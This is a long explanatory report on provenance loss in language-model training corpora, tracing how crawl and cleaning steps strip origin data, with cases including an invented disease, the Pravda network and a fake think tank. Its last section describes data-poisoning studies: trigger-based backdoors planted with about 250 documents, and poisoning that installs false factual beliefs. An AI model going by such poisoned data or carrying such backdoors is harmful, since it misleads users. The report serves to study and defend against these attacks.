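# Provenance tracking for training corpora: keeping fabricated and laundered texts out of language models

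## What is provenance in a training corpus, and where is it lost?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting, trillions of times, the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents called its training corpus. Most of this material comes from crawls, which are dated collections of web pages that software gathers automatically. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes the largest public one, and its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers mix their data differently, but most include a web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl's, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

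Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who made it, and whose hands it passed through. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, use the word more narrowly, for a text's origin and creation, and call the later changes "lineage". The wider sense is more useful for forged texts, because their origin is often hidden as they change hands.

### One article on its way to the model

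In an invented example, the *Tarnmouth Herald*, a regional newspaper, reports on 3 March that a water company found too much lead at two of nine sampling points. The page shows the names of the paper and the reporter, the date, a link to the company's test results and a copyright line. On 5 March the editors add a correction to say that there were nineteen sampling points.

When a crawler copies a page, it stores the copy in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. The technical record of the page's origin is never fuller than at this point. A sample record in Merity's *Navigating the WARC file format* (2014) includes the web address, the time of capture to the second, the server's network address and headers, and two hashes (short codes that change if the content changes). This is good evidence that a certain server sent certain bytes at a certain moment, but it doesn't show who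 wrote them. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) requires four fields in every record, an identifier, a length, a date and a type, and none of them concerns authorship. The date records when the page was captured, not when it was published. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 2.14 billion pages, only 0.7 billion of them at addresses new to the archive, so a page with an August 2026 capture date may well be years old.

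The next step is extraction, in which a program pulls the readable text out of the page's code. In the August crawl, the full records take up 84.78 tebibytes compressed and the plain-text versions 5.84, about 7 per cent as much. Most of the difference is scripts and layout, and losing them does no harm. But extraction also removes the *Herald*'s link to the test results, leaving only the linked words. Common Crawl's plain-text files still give the web address and capture time above each text.

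Many developers ignore those files and run their own extractor over the full records. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, put the output of three common extractors through the same filters and found that 61% of the surviving pages survived under only one of the three. Whether the *Herald*'s article reaches a model may therefore depend on how its web designer built the page. The extractors also differ in what they recover about origin. *CORTEX* (2026) warns that one of the three, Resiliparse, does not reliably recover publication dates, and its comparison of five data pipelines marks only one as extracting metadata.

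After that, a text's origin survives only where it appears in the body, and how much of that remains depends on the cleaning rules. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to extract and clean pages in one pass. Their rules keep bylines but delete copyright footers and contact details, and their grading prompt lists a date or a byline among the "trivial pieces" that an extraction can omit without losing marks. In one of their examples, a news-agency story keeps its dateline, "TSHWANE, South Africa, Nov. 14 (UPI)", because the dateline runs into the first sentence. It gives the agency and the day, but not the year. In another, a property blogger's post loses the site's heading, the line with the posting date and the copyright notice, leaving a first-person text that doesn't identify its writer.

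Corpus builders remove date lines deliberately, because they consider them clutter when the goal is to teach a model English. People who clean web pages for other purposes also treat such details as clutter. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertising firm's page cleaner whose list of unwanted phrases includes "Written by", "Published at", "Source" and "Publisher".

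The best public account of the later steps is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for unwanted web addresses, length, odd symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language left 38.8 billion. Filtering for English alone removes most documents, since *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40% of documents in Common Crawl pass as English. Of these filters, only the address blocklist depends on where a page came from, and it targets spam and pornography, so it isn't designed to catch a forged newspaper.

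Quality filters do not help much either, because they measure how closely a text resembles chosen examples. The developers of Olmo 3 trained theirs to favour text that resembles question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations. An older filter, CCNet, scores text by how well a statistical model of Wikipedia's language predicts it. Neither score depends on whether the *Herald* exists or on its record, so a forger who writes clean newspaper prose can expect the same score as a real newspaper.

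Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical texts, is where the article may lose its publisher altogether. Exact copies make up most of what the crawls contain. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing them reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and in Olmo 3's already filtered pool they were 67% of the total. Near-copies are harder. The usual method turns each document into a set of short overlapping word sequences and compares two sets, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

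J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an aggregator site reposts the *Herald*'s article under its own header and footer. If each version has 600 sequences and they share 570, their similarity is 570/630, or about 90%. That is well above the 75% threshold that Olmo 3's developers aimed at when they removed near-copies from their academic papers. For web pages, this step is meant to catch texts that differ only in their headers or footers, which is where a publisher's name usually appears.

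From each cluster of near-copies, Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date. Between two captures of the *Herald*'s own page, this rule favours the corrected one. But if the crawler reached the *Herald* on 10 April and the aggregator on 20 April, the pipeline discards the *Herald*'s article and keeps the aggregator's copy, which was made on 3 March and lacks the correction. A further pass deletes passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, keeping at least one occurrence, so the company's long quoted statement could be deleted from the article and kept on an unrelated page. A thoroughly reworded copy shares few sequences with the original, so it passes all these checks and looks like a second report of the same lead.

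Developers then decide how much of each kind of text the model will see, a step called mixing. Olmo 3's developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, making 480 bins. They chose the proportions of topics by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on tests. They also repeated the pages with high quality scores. At this stage the *Herald*'s article is a page about politics in, say, the sixteenth band, and the developers don't consider who published it. Wikipedia remains a separate source, but it supplies only 0.04% of the final mixture, compared with 76% for general web pages.

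Last, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in which everything it learns is stored, so as to reduce this quantity:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gives that token after seeing the earlier ones. The formula has no symbol for publisher, date or truth. If the web address is not among the tokens, it cannot affect what the model learns from the page. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that a news page's address reveals its country and outlet, and that both disappear when developers reduce a corpus to plain text.

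A dataset's files may well hold a text's address in a separate field, even though the model is trained only on the text. In that case, the developer can still look up the origin and easily restore the label. But if the surviving copy is an aggregator's, the label would be wrong.

### Fabricated texts, laundered texts and their neighbours

A text is fabricated if someone made up its facts, author or origin and presented them as real. For example, someone might set up a site that looks like the *Herald*'s and post a made-up interview under the name of a reporter who does not exist. In the interview, the water company's chief engineer admits to hiding the lead results for years.

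A laundered text has passed through intermediaries that hide its origin and make it seem to come from a respectable or independent source. Suppose the water company's public relations agency writes a paper that blames the lead readings on a laboratory mistake. A "Clean Water Forum", which the agency pays, publishes the paper as its own research. A trade magazine summarises it, and a local blog cites the magazine. A crawler collects the three documents from three addresses, and nothing in them leads back to the company. Even if the agency is right about the laboratory, the apparent source is false, and so is the impression that three parties reached the same view separately.

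Honest errors, fiction and labelled AI-written text all differ from fabrication. The *Herald*'s "nine" was wrong, but the newspaper wrote it and believed it. Fiction and AI-written text are not deceptive when they are presented openly as such. But the label, such as "short story", "satire" or "generated with AI", is often in a heading or footer that cleaning can remove. A model may then train on a text that is indistinguishable from a fabricated one, although nobody fabricated it.

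Data pipelines also produce unlabelled machine text. The system that Yu and colleagues built can replace a page with a language model's paraphrase when the page seems worthless as it stands but has some educational value. The model is instructed not to add notes about what was removed. The resulting document is no longer the one its author wrote, though this is not laundering, since nobody means to deceive and the developers describe the method openly.

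Licence laundering is mostly a different offence from laundering a text's origin. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for reposting a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, typically by someone who does not own it. The text may be genuine even though the permission is false. A blogger who copies the *Herald*'s article, names the *Herald*, and marks the page as free to reuse has laundered the licence but not the origin. In both kinds of laundering, someone other than the source attaches the label. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the open licence on a corpus such as FineWeb covers the compilation, not the documents inside it. They wanted only openly licensed text, so they left out whole sources where they could not be confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, including the scholarly index OpenAlex and the transcript collection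 YouTube Commons. They concede that some mislabelled works may still remain in their corpus.

### Authentic, reliable, true

A text is authentic if it is what it purports to be. Source reliability is how often a source's factual claims turn out to be right. Truth belongs to the single claim. People run the three together constantly, and they come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | Authentic? | Source usually right? | Claim true? |
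|---|---|---|---|
| The water company's own press release, with a false lead reading | Yes | Often | No |
| A forged letter from the chief engineer that happens to give the correct readings | No | Unknown: the forger has no record | Yes |
| The *Herald*'s "nine" sampling points | Yes | Yes | No |
| A rumour site's correct scoop about the lead | Yes | No | Yes |
| The imitation *Herald*'s invented interview | No | No: the good record is the real *Herald*'s | No |

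Each column needs different evidence. A signed record of origin, such as a Content Credential, could be relevant to the first, and a count of past errors is relevant to the second. The third needs someone to test the water.

Authenticity matters even if one only wants true answers from a model, because a source's good record is evidence for a text only if the text really comes from that source. Suppose, with invented figures, that the real *Herald* is right 95% of the time and its imitator 20%, and that a reader thinks it 60% likely that an article is from the real *Herald*. With nothing else to go on, the chance that a claim in it is true is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65. Proof of authenticity would raise it to 0.95. In general, the less certain the origin, the less a reader can rely on the source's reputation. Authenticity doesn't guarantee truth, however, and the lead reading in the press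 release is false even with proof that the company wrote it.

### Learning a claim and looking it up

A model can repeat the imitation *Herald*'s story for two reasons. It may have learned the claim during training, which stored it in the weights. Or, in a process called retrieval, the system around the model may have searched the web when the user asked, found the page, and given the model its text along with the question. As Hohensinner and colleagues put it, training data changes the weights directly, while text supplied with a question leaves them unchanged.

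A forger can use a fake page to influence a model's answers through retrieval or through the model's weights. For retrieval, the page has to rank well in a search and compete with the handful of other pages returned. It can take effect within days, but the effect ends once the page drops out of the search results. To affect the weights, the page has to get through every step from crawl to mixing and compete with everything else in the corpus on the same subject, and it has no effect until a new model is trained. Deleting the page later doesn't change models already trained on it.

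A model's weights contain no link back to the documents that shaped them. Retrieval keeps the address of each page, so a user can check it, although for a laundered text that address belongs to the last intermediary. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a source to support it, which is easy to mistake for retrieval. Hohensinner and colleagues object that this only simulates tracing, since the source found may have had no part in producing the claim.

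Much of the published evidence on false texts in AI systems doesn't separate the two routes by which a model can pick them up, training and search. If a chatbot with web search repeats a week-old hoax, and its underlying model finished training months ago, the test measured search ranking and how readily the model accepts a page it is given, not corrupted training. A test can show the effects of training when search is off and the false text predates the model's training data. Tests of live chatbots are often ambiguous because the experimenter may not know whether the system ran a search for a given question. The two routes can also interact, since what a model learned about the *Herald* in training can affect how likely it is to accept claims from a page that carries the *Herald*'s name.

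## How do fabricated texts enter training data, and how is their origin hidden?

Getting a text into a crawl takes almost no effort, because anyone can put up a web page and most later filters check its prose, not its publisher. Making the text seem to come from a credible source is harder. This tends to happen in stages, as one site or writer after another makes it look more respectable. Three cases from 2024 to 2026 are documented well enough to trace these stages: a disease that a researcher in Sweden invented as a test, a network of news sites that a company in Crimea operates, and a think tank that listed experts who had never heard of it.

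### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition, bixonimania, in which blue light from screens makes the eyes sore and discolours the eyelids. She lectures on language models and had found that few of her students knew where the models' information comes from. In a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted a case that would leave traces through the whole system. She reasoned that language models are built mostly on Common Crawl, so anything that looked credible enough to stay in the data could reappear in an answer.

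*Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in Smithsonian magazine, recounts how Osmanovic Thunström's team started with two posts on the blogging site Medium in early 2024. Blog posts have little authority, and she thought that at most the disease's name might turn up in a model. To add authority, she invented a university, because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher, because people count for more than companies. Her team then posted two papers by "Lazljiv Izgubljenovic" of "Asteria Horizon University" on Preprints.org, a preprint server for studies that have not yet been peer-reviewed. The papers made the blog rumour look like clinical research, with authors, an affiliation and a trial.

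The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser". The title of the second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design" (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial). At least one of the papers states outright that all of it is made up, including its fifty participants. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a Professor Ross Geller, a character in the sitcom *Friends*, and the funders include the Galactic Triad and the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The name is also wrong for an eye condition, since doctors use "-mania" only in psychiatry. Unlike a "satire" label in a page's footer, these warnings were in the body of the text, so ordinary cleaning would have left most of them in.

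In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

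The earliest answers, from April 2024, almost certainly came from retrieval, although she treats the answers as a demonstration of how training data works. The first blog post dates from mid-March 2024, and a few weeks is too short for a page to reach a model through training. The second preprint went up on 6 May, after the April answers. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Models that finished training later may well have learned about the disease from their corpora, but her account includes no test with search switched off.

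Bixonimania gained the most respectability when people outside the experiment cited it. In November 2024, three dermatologists at a teaching hospital in India published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. They studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, called periorbital melanosis or POM, and found that patients with more severe POM spent more time at screens. Directly after discussing screen time, they cited the second preprint and wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was underway.

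That sentence linked the claim to three real doctors, 250 real patients and a peer-reviewed journal, and it left out nearly all the warnings. The only ones a reader of the article still sees are the invented author's name and the odd title, in the fourth of thirteen references. Banchhor and colleagues had apparently not read the paper they cited. Nobody at this step meant to deceive anyone, so it was not laundering in the strict sense, but the effect was much the same. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models more likely to present the disease as real. That is plausible, but she reports no comparison of their answers before and after the citation. The article did give the claim a second way into training data, because it is in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers that some corpus builders use as a separate source.

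*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same researchers, who flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in PubMed Central. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Typically, a plausible but nonexistent title appeared with an identifier for an unrelated paper, so an editor who followed the identifier would notice the mismatch. The bixonimania reference would have passed that check because its link led to the paper it named, and someone had to read the preprint to discover the problem.

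The journal took sixteen months to act. Its editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and the notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as a reason, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". It adds that the editors no longer trust the "accuracy or provenance of the work", and that the authors disagree. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported on the hoax.

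Neither step affects copies that crawlers had already made. The preprint also carried a Creative Commons licence that let anyone redistribute it, so it could have qualified for a corpus of openly licensed text. The retraction notice is a separate document at its own address, so a corpus can include the article without it. The notice also doesn't name the disease. Even if a model trained on both documents, the word "bixonimania" would appear only in the article, in a sentence that presents it as real.

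### The Pravda network

Bixonimania depended on a handful of pages about a word that nobody else used, whereas the Pravda network publishes thousands of pages a day on widely covered subjects. VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025.

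The Pravda network mostly republishes what others have written. Its software collects items from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them by machine and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) lists TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT as its five main sources as of March 2026. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.) The EU has restricted several of these outlets, but an RT article republished by the network appears at an address that no one has blocked, in a local language and on a page that looks like local news.

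In February 2026, the network helped spread a story that began elsewhere. The website of Radio Prima Belgique, a local station that mainly covers entertainment, published a short article about a phone call in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, supposedly told the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, that the front was "catastrophic" and that Ukraine was short of soldiers. DFRLab found no government statement about the call and no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported it, and concludes that it probably never took place. How the story got onto the station's site remains unexplained.

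On 3 February nine Telegram channels, including those of Russian war correspondents, passed the story on and cited the station as their source. The station was a believable source for a claim about a Belgian prime minister because it was Belgian and had no obvious interest in the war. Twenty Pravda sites also published the story, and some named the war correspondents as additional sources, though the correspondents had only repeated the station's article. The Pravda sites spread the story across countries, and together the channels and sites used eleven languages. A crawler could therefore collect about twenty documents that all trace back to one source. Deduplication would not group the translations, since a text in Greek shares almost no word sequences with the same text in Dutch.

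Counts of the network's sites vary considerably. DFRLab counts more than 150 websites and more than eighty languages. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, counts 87 sites, which it describes as a central domain with dozens of subdomains. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 domains and subdomains, all of them new. The counts probably differ partly because the groups counted at different times and differed on whether to treat a subdomain as a site.

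The exact daily output is also uncertain, but it is in the thousands of articles. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports an American Sunlight Project figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,800 a day. Later totals suggest a slower pace. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* puts the total at 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025. If 3.6 million of those date from 2024, at most 1.5 million date from the first 220 days of 2025, which is fewer than 7,000 a day. ISD's mid-November totals of 5.8 to 6 million imply about 7,000 to 9,000 a day between then and 8 August.

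Few people read these sites, which is one reason researchers suspect the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project wrote in February 2025 that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. The evidence for this aim is indirect. The pages are automated and largely identical, and there are far more of them than any reader could use. There is better evidence of intent for another Russian operation. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes leaked documents about a firm called the Social Design Agency, which planned tens of thousands of clone websites, expecting their content to also reach language models and shape their answers.

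Ordinary websites have given the Pravda network credibility by linking to its articles. ISD found 919 sites outside the network that did so between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts then read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. On another 11%, the writer mentioned that it was Russian but not that it belonged to an influence operation, and on only 3% did the writer explain what the network was. On the remaining 5%, the link was in a peripheral place, such as a comment section. More than three quarters of the pages were on commentary sites, but outlets including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also linked to Pravda as a normal source.

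ISD's analysts coded how each page treated the link, not whether the claim behind it was false, so some of these writers may have cited Pravda for something accurate, such as a translated speech. The links still help the network because search engines count a link as a sign of trust even when the writer disputes the article. Training corpora usually omit the link's address, so a claim that a journalist took from Pravda appears there only as part of the journalist's article.

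Something similar can happen on Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies disinformation, searched Wikipedia for links to Pravda sites and found articles that cited them as references. Corpus builders often include Wikipedia as a separate source because they trust it. If they strip out the footnotes, a sentence based on a Pravda page looks like any other sentence in the encyclopedia.

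### A think tank with borrowed names

The Pravda network republishes propaganda at new web addresses, while the International Burke Institute placed propaganda alongside respectable scholarship. OpenAI came across the institute while investigating social media posts that users in Russia had written with ChatGPT, and published its findings on 25 August 2026 as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

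The institute's website, which dates from February 2025, describes an "expert community" in Israel and gives a street address there, making the institute appear to come from a country other than Russia. The site also listed experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one listed scholar, Susan Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no connection with the institute. Two others, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before it existed. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Brandt) adds that at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts on the list had never heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied the website's claim that it was a partner.

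The institute supplied its experts with publications by copying other people's work. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and some had the wrong author. An article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor by Yunas Samad of Bradford University, published by Cambridge University Press, appeared under the name of a professor in Nottingham. An article on migration by three staff of the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the real authors is called Kate Hooper, so the false byline may have resulted from a botched picture search rather than a deliberate choice. After OpenAI's report, the website changed the name to Hooper's.

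This material surrounded the institute's own products, a "sovereignty index" on which Russia did well and Western countries badly, and a series of reports on individual countries. One of the articles mentions Germany's "Svetofor coalition", meaning the three-party government that Germans call the traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German author would be unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concludes that the text was machine-translated from a Slavic original. This trace of the text's origin survived because it was in the prose itself.

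The operators made only limited use of ChatGPT, for posts and comments that promoted the site. These were mostly in English, and the operators instructed ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker had written them. OpenAI's models did not produce the articles. According to Meta's findings, reported by Brandt, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting platforms. Osmanovic Thunström took the same step with her preprints, but she planted clues that they were fake, which the operators had no reason to do.

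The institute rejects the accusations and told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and keeps an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". OpenAI's examples of misattributed articles contradict the claim of full attribution. It is less clear who controls the institute. OpenAI attributes the ChatGPT accounts to Russia, calling this "very likely", but it also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences. It could not establish how they were connected with the operators.

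The posts reached few people. OpenAI considers the infrastructure more significant than the audience, and does not claim that any of this text is in a training corpus. If a crawler did collect the site, a pipeline that keeps the most recently crawled of several near-copies, as Olmo 3's does, might discard the original migration article and keep the institute's version, which lists the food scientist as the author. Deduplication would not remove the sovereignty reports, because they are not copies of anything.

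Israel, like Russia, has an interest in this method. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which an American advertising firm runs and Israel pays for. The institute published more than a hundred AI-written essays in its first month, apparently so that chatbots would retrieve them when searching the web.

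### What one audit found in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to trace state propaganda from the web into a model. Researchers searched Common Crawl's index for the sites of several known propaganda operations, then tested whether a model could recite what the crawls contained.

For the test, the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. A base model has been trained only to continue text, without the later training that turns it into a conversational assistant and tends to mask what it has memorised. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If the model produces the rest in the original wording, that text was almost certainly in its training data, because several sentences would not match word for word by chance.

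| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article of January 2023 on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost verbatim |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty shells, with no article text in those checked | Not reproduced |
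| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One reproduced almost verbatim |
| The English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not possible: most of it is later than the model |

Common Crawl missed the articles on the Glassbridge pages because they appear only after the visitor's browser has run a script, and its crawler copies a page's code without running scripts. The operation's press releases load without a script, so the crawler copied those in full. Pravda's site is much easier to crawl because it publishes a sitemap, a list of all its pages, and points crawlers to it. DFRLab cites the sitemap as part of the reason for the thousandfold rise, and suggests that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rank the site as more valuable. However, a sitemap is weak evidence of a plan to reach language models, because any site that wants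 search traffic will have one.

The RT result is the strongest in the audit, and DFRLab attributes it to the heavy archiving of the article. Repetition does help a model to memorise a text, which would also explain why the model showed no similar sign of memorising 10,000 different pages from Reliable Russian News. But seventeen captures of one page are identical or nearly so, and Meta removes duplicates before training, so the model may have memorised the article from reposts on other websites instead. DFRLab reports on only one RT article, so its result does not show how much of RT's output the model could recite.

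The negative results are also inconclusive, because models memorise only a small part of their training text word for word and can pick up a claim from a text they cannot recite. DFRLab takes the failure with Reliable Russian News as a sign that Doppelgänger has "made little progress in compromising LLMs". The test could have failed because Meta's filters removed the site, or because the model trained on it and learned its claims without memorising the wording.

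The texts the model recited had not been laundered. RT published the false article about the laboratories under its own name. The press release came from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, and advertised a CGTN documentary about the Iraq War. It had also gone out through the distribution service PR Newswire, so the model may never have seen the Glassbridge copy. The audit therefore shows that a large model absorbed state media whose origin was not hidden. It does not show that the model absorbed text that had passed through Pravda, although DFRLab says at the outset that training data "has already been compromised".

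For Pravda, the evidence shows only that its articles were in a crawl. Most of them are newer than the model, and DFRLab knew of no sufficiently large and open model on which it could test them. DFRLab itself points out that pages in a crawl don't necessarily end up in a training set. Its statement that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is a prediction.

The 40,000 Pravda articles equal about 0.002% of the two billion or so pages in a monthly crawl, or one page in 50,000. This comparison is rough because the 40,000 is a total for the whole archive, built up over a year or so of crawls, while the two billion is the size of one crawl. If the crawler copied each article once and the copies were spread evenly over twelve crawls, a single crawl would hold about 3,300 of them, or one page in 600,000. If it kept returning to the same articles, a single crawl might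 hold nearly all 40,000.

Pravda's share is higher among English pages alone, because the 40,000 covers only the English-language site, while the two billion covers every language. English makes up about 40% of the crawl, so the ratio among English pages would be closer to one in 20,000. Filtering would raise the share further if clean news prose passes the early filters more often than the average page does. Deduplication could lower it, to the extent that the network repeats itself in the same language.

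Even an exact percentage would be a poor guide to influence. DFRLab cites an October 2025 experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a model, whatever their share of the training data. A false claim's influence also depends mainly on how many other texts cover the same subject, not on the two billion pages about other subjects. An enormous amount of genuine reporting exists to offset 40,000 articles on the war in Ukraine as a whole, but the station's article and its copies may be nearly all there is about a phone call between Zelenskyy and De Wever that probably never happened.

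## Do such texts change what models say and believe?

The 250-document experiment that DFRLab cites is a study of data poisoning, which means placing texts in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

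Each of these documents consisted of ordinary prose, a trigger phrase, and then random pieces of words. A model that learns this pattern has a backdoor, meaning it writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger and then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

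The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, of which the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. Their share of the largest model's training data was more than twenty times smaller, but the attack worked just as well, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

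This result supports only limited conclusions, because the documents trained the models to write gibberish in response to a trigger, not to hold a false belief. Presumably the remaining 260 billion tokens did not contain the trigger and so did not train the model to respond to it differently, which is probably why extra clean text made so little difference. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide for claims about a widely covered subject such as the war in Ukraine. It may be a better one for a made-up word such as "bixonimania", but Souly and colleagues did not test any factual claims.

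Backdoors can also fade. In another set of runs, the researchers taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked. When they continued training on clean text alone, the trigger slowly lost its effect.

### False claims in the training text

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), did include false claims. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put the models through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, to see whether it would undo the poisoning. It did so for only one of their four attacks, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

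One of the attacks that survived needed no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and wrote poisoned texts that always favoured one product in each pair or gave the wrong answer to the comparison. Texas is far larger than California, but after post-training the largest model stated that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both. Poisoned models of every size favoured the planted answers more than clean models did. Unlike a backdoor, which affects only people who use the trigger, such an attack affects anyone who asks about the subject.

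False claims seem to need more text than gibberish does. The attack that made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger survived post-training at 0.001%, but Zhang and colleagues did not try the false comparisons below 0.1%. A budget of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or one to two million for each comparison, depending on whether the products and the facts shared the budget. Their poisoned texts also had an advantage over propaganda articles, because they were written as conversations between a user and an assistant, which is how people would later question the model.

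Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could tamper with 0.1% of a model's training data. They cite an estimate that someone could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, so an attacker could reach almost 0.3% of that dataset through Wikipedia alone. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's final mixture, and the same calculation there gives 0.0026%, nearly forty times less than 0.1%.

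Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of medical misinformation in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made 0.001% of the training data false, and harmful answers to adversarial questions rose by 4.8%. The effect was small, but the models' scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed it.

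Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. It tests whether a claim is true, regardless of where the model learned it. This works in medicine because much of the subject is settled, but no comparable database could have shown that Zelenskyy did not phone De Wever in February 2026.

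### How deep a false belief can go

A model may repeat a false claim when asked about it directly, yet ignore the claim in other tasks or drop it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to belief, meaning that a false claim behaves like what the model learned in ordinary training.

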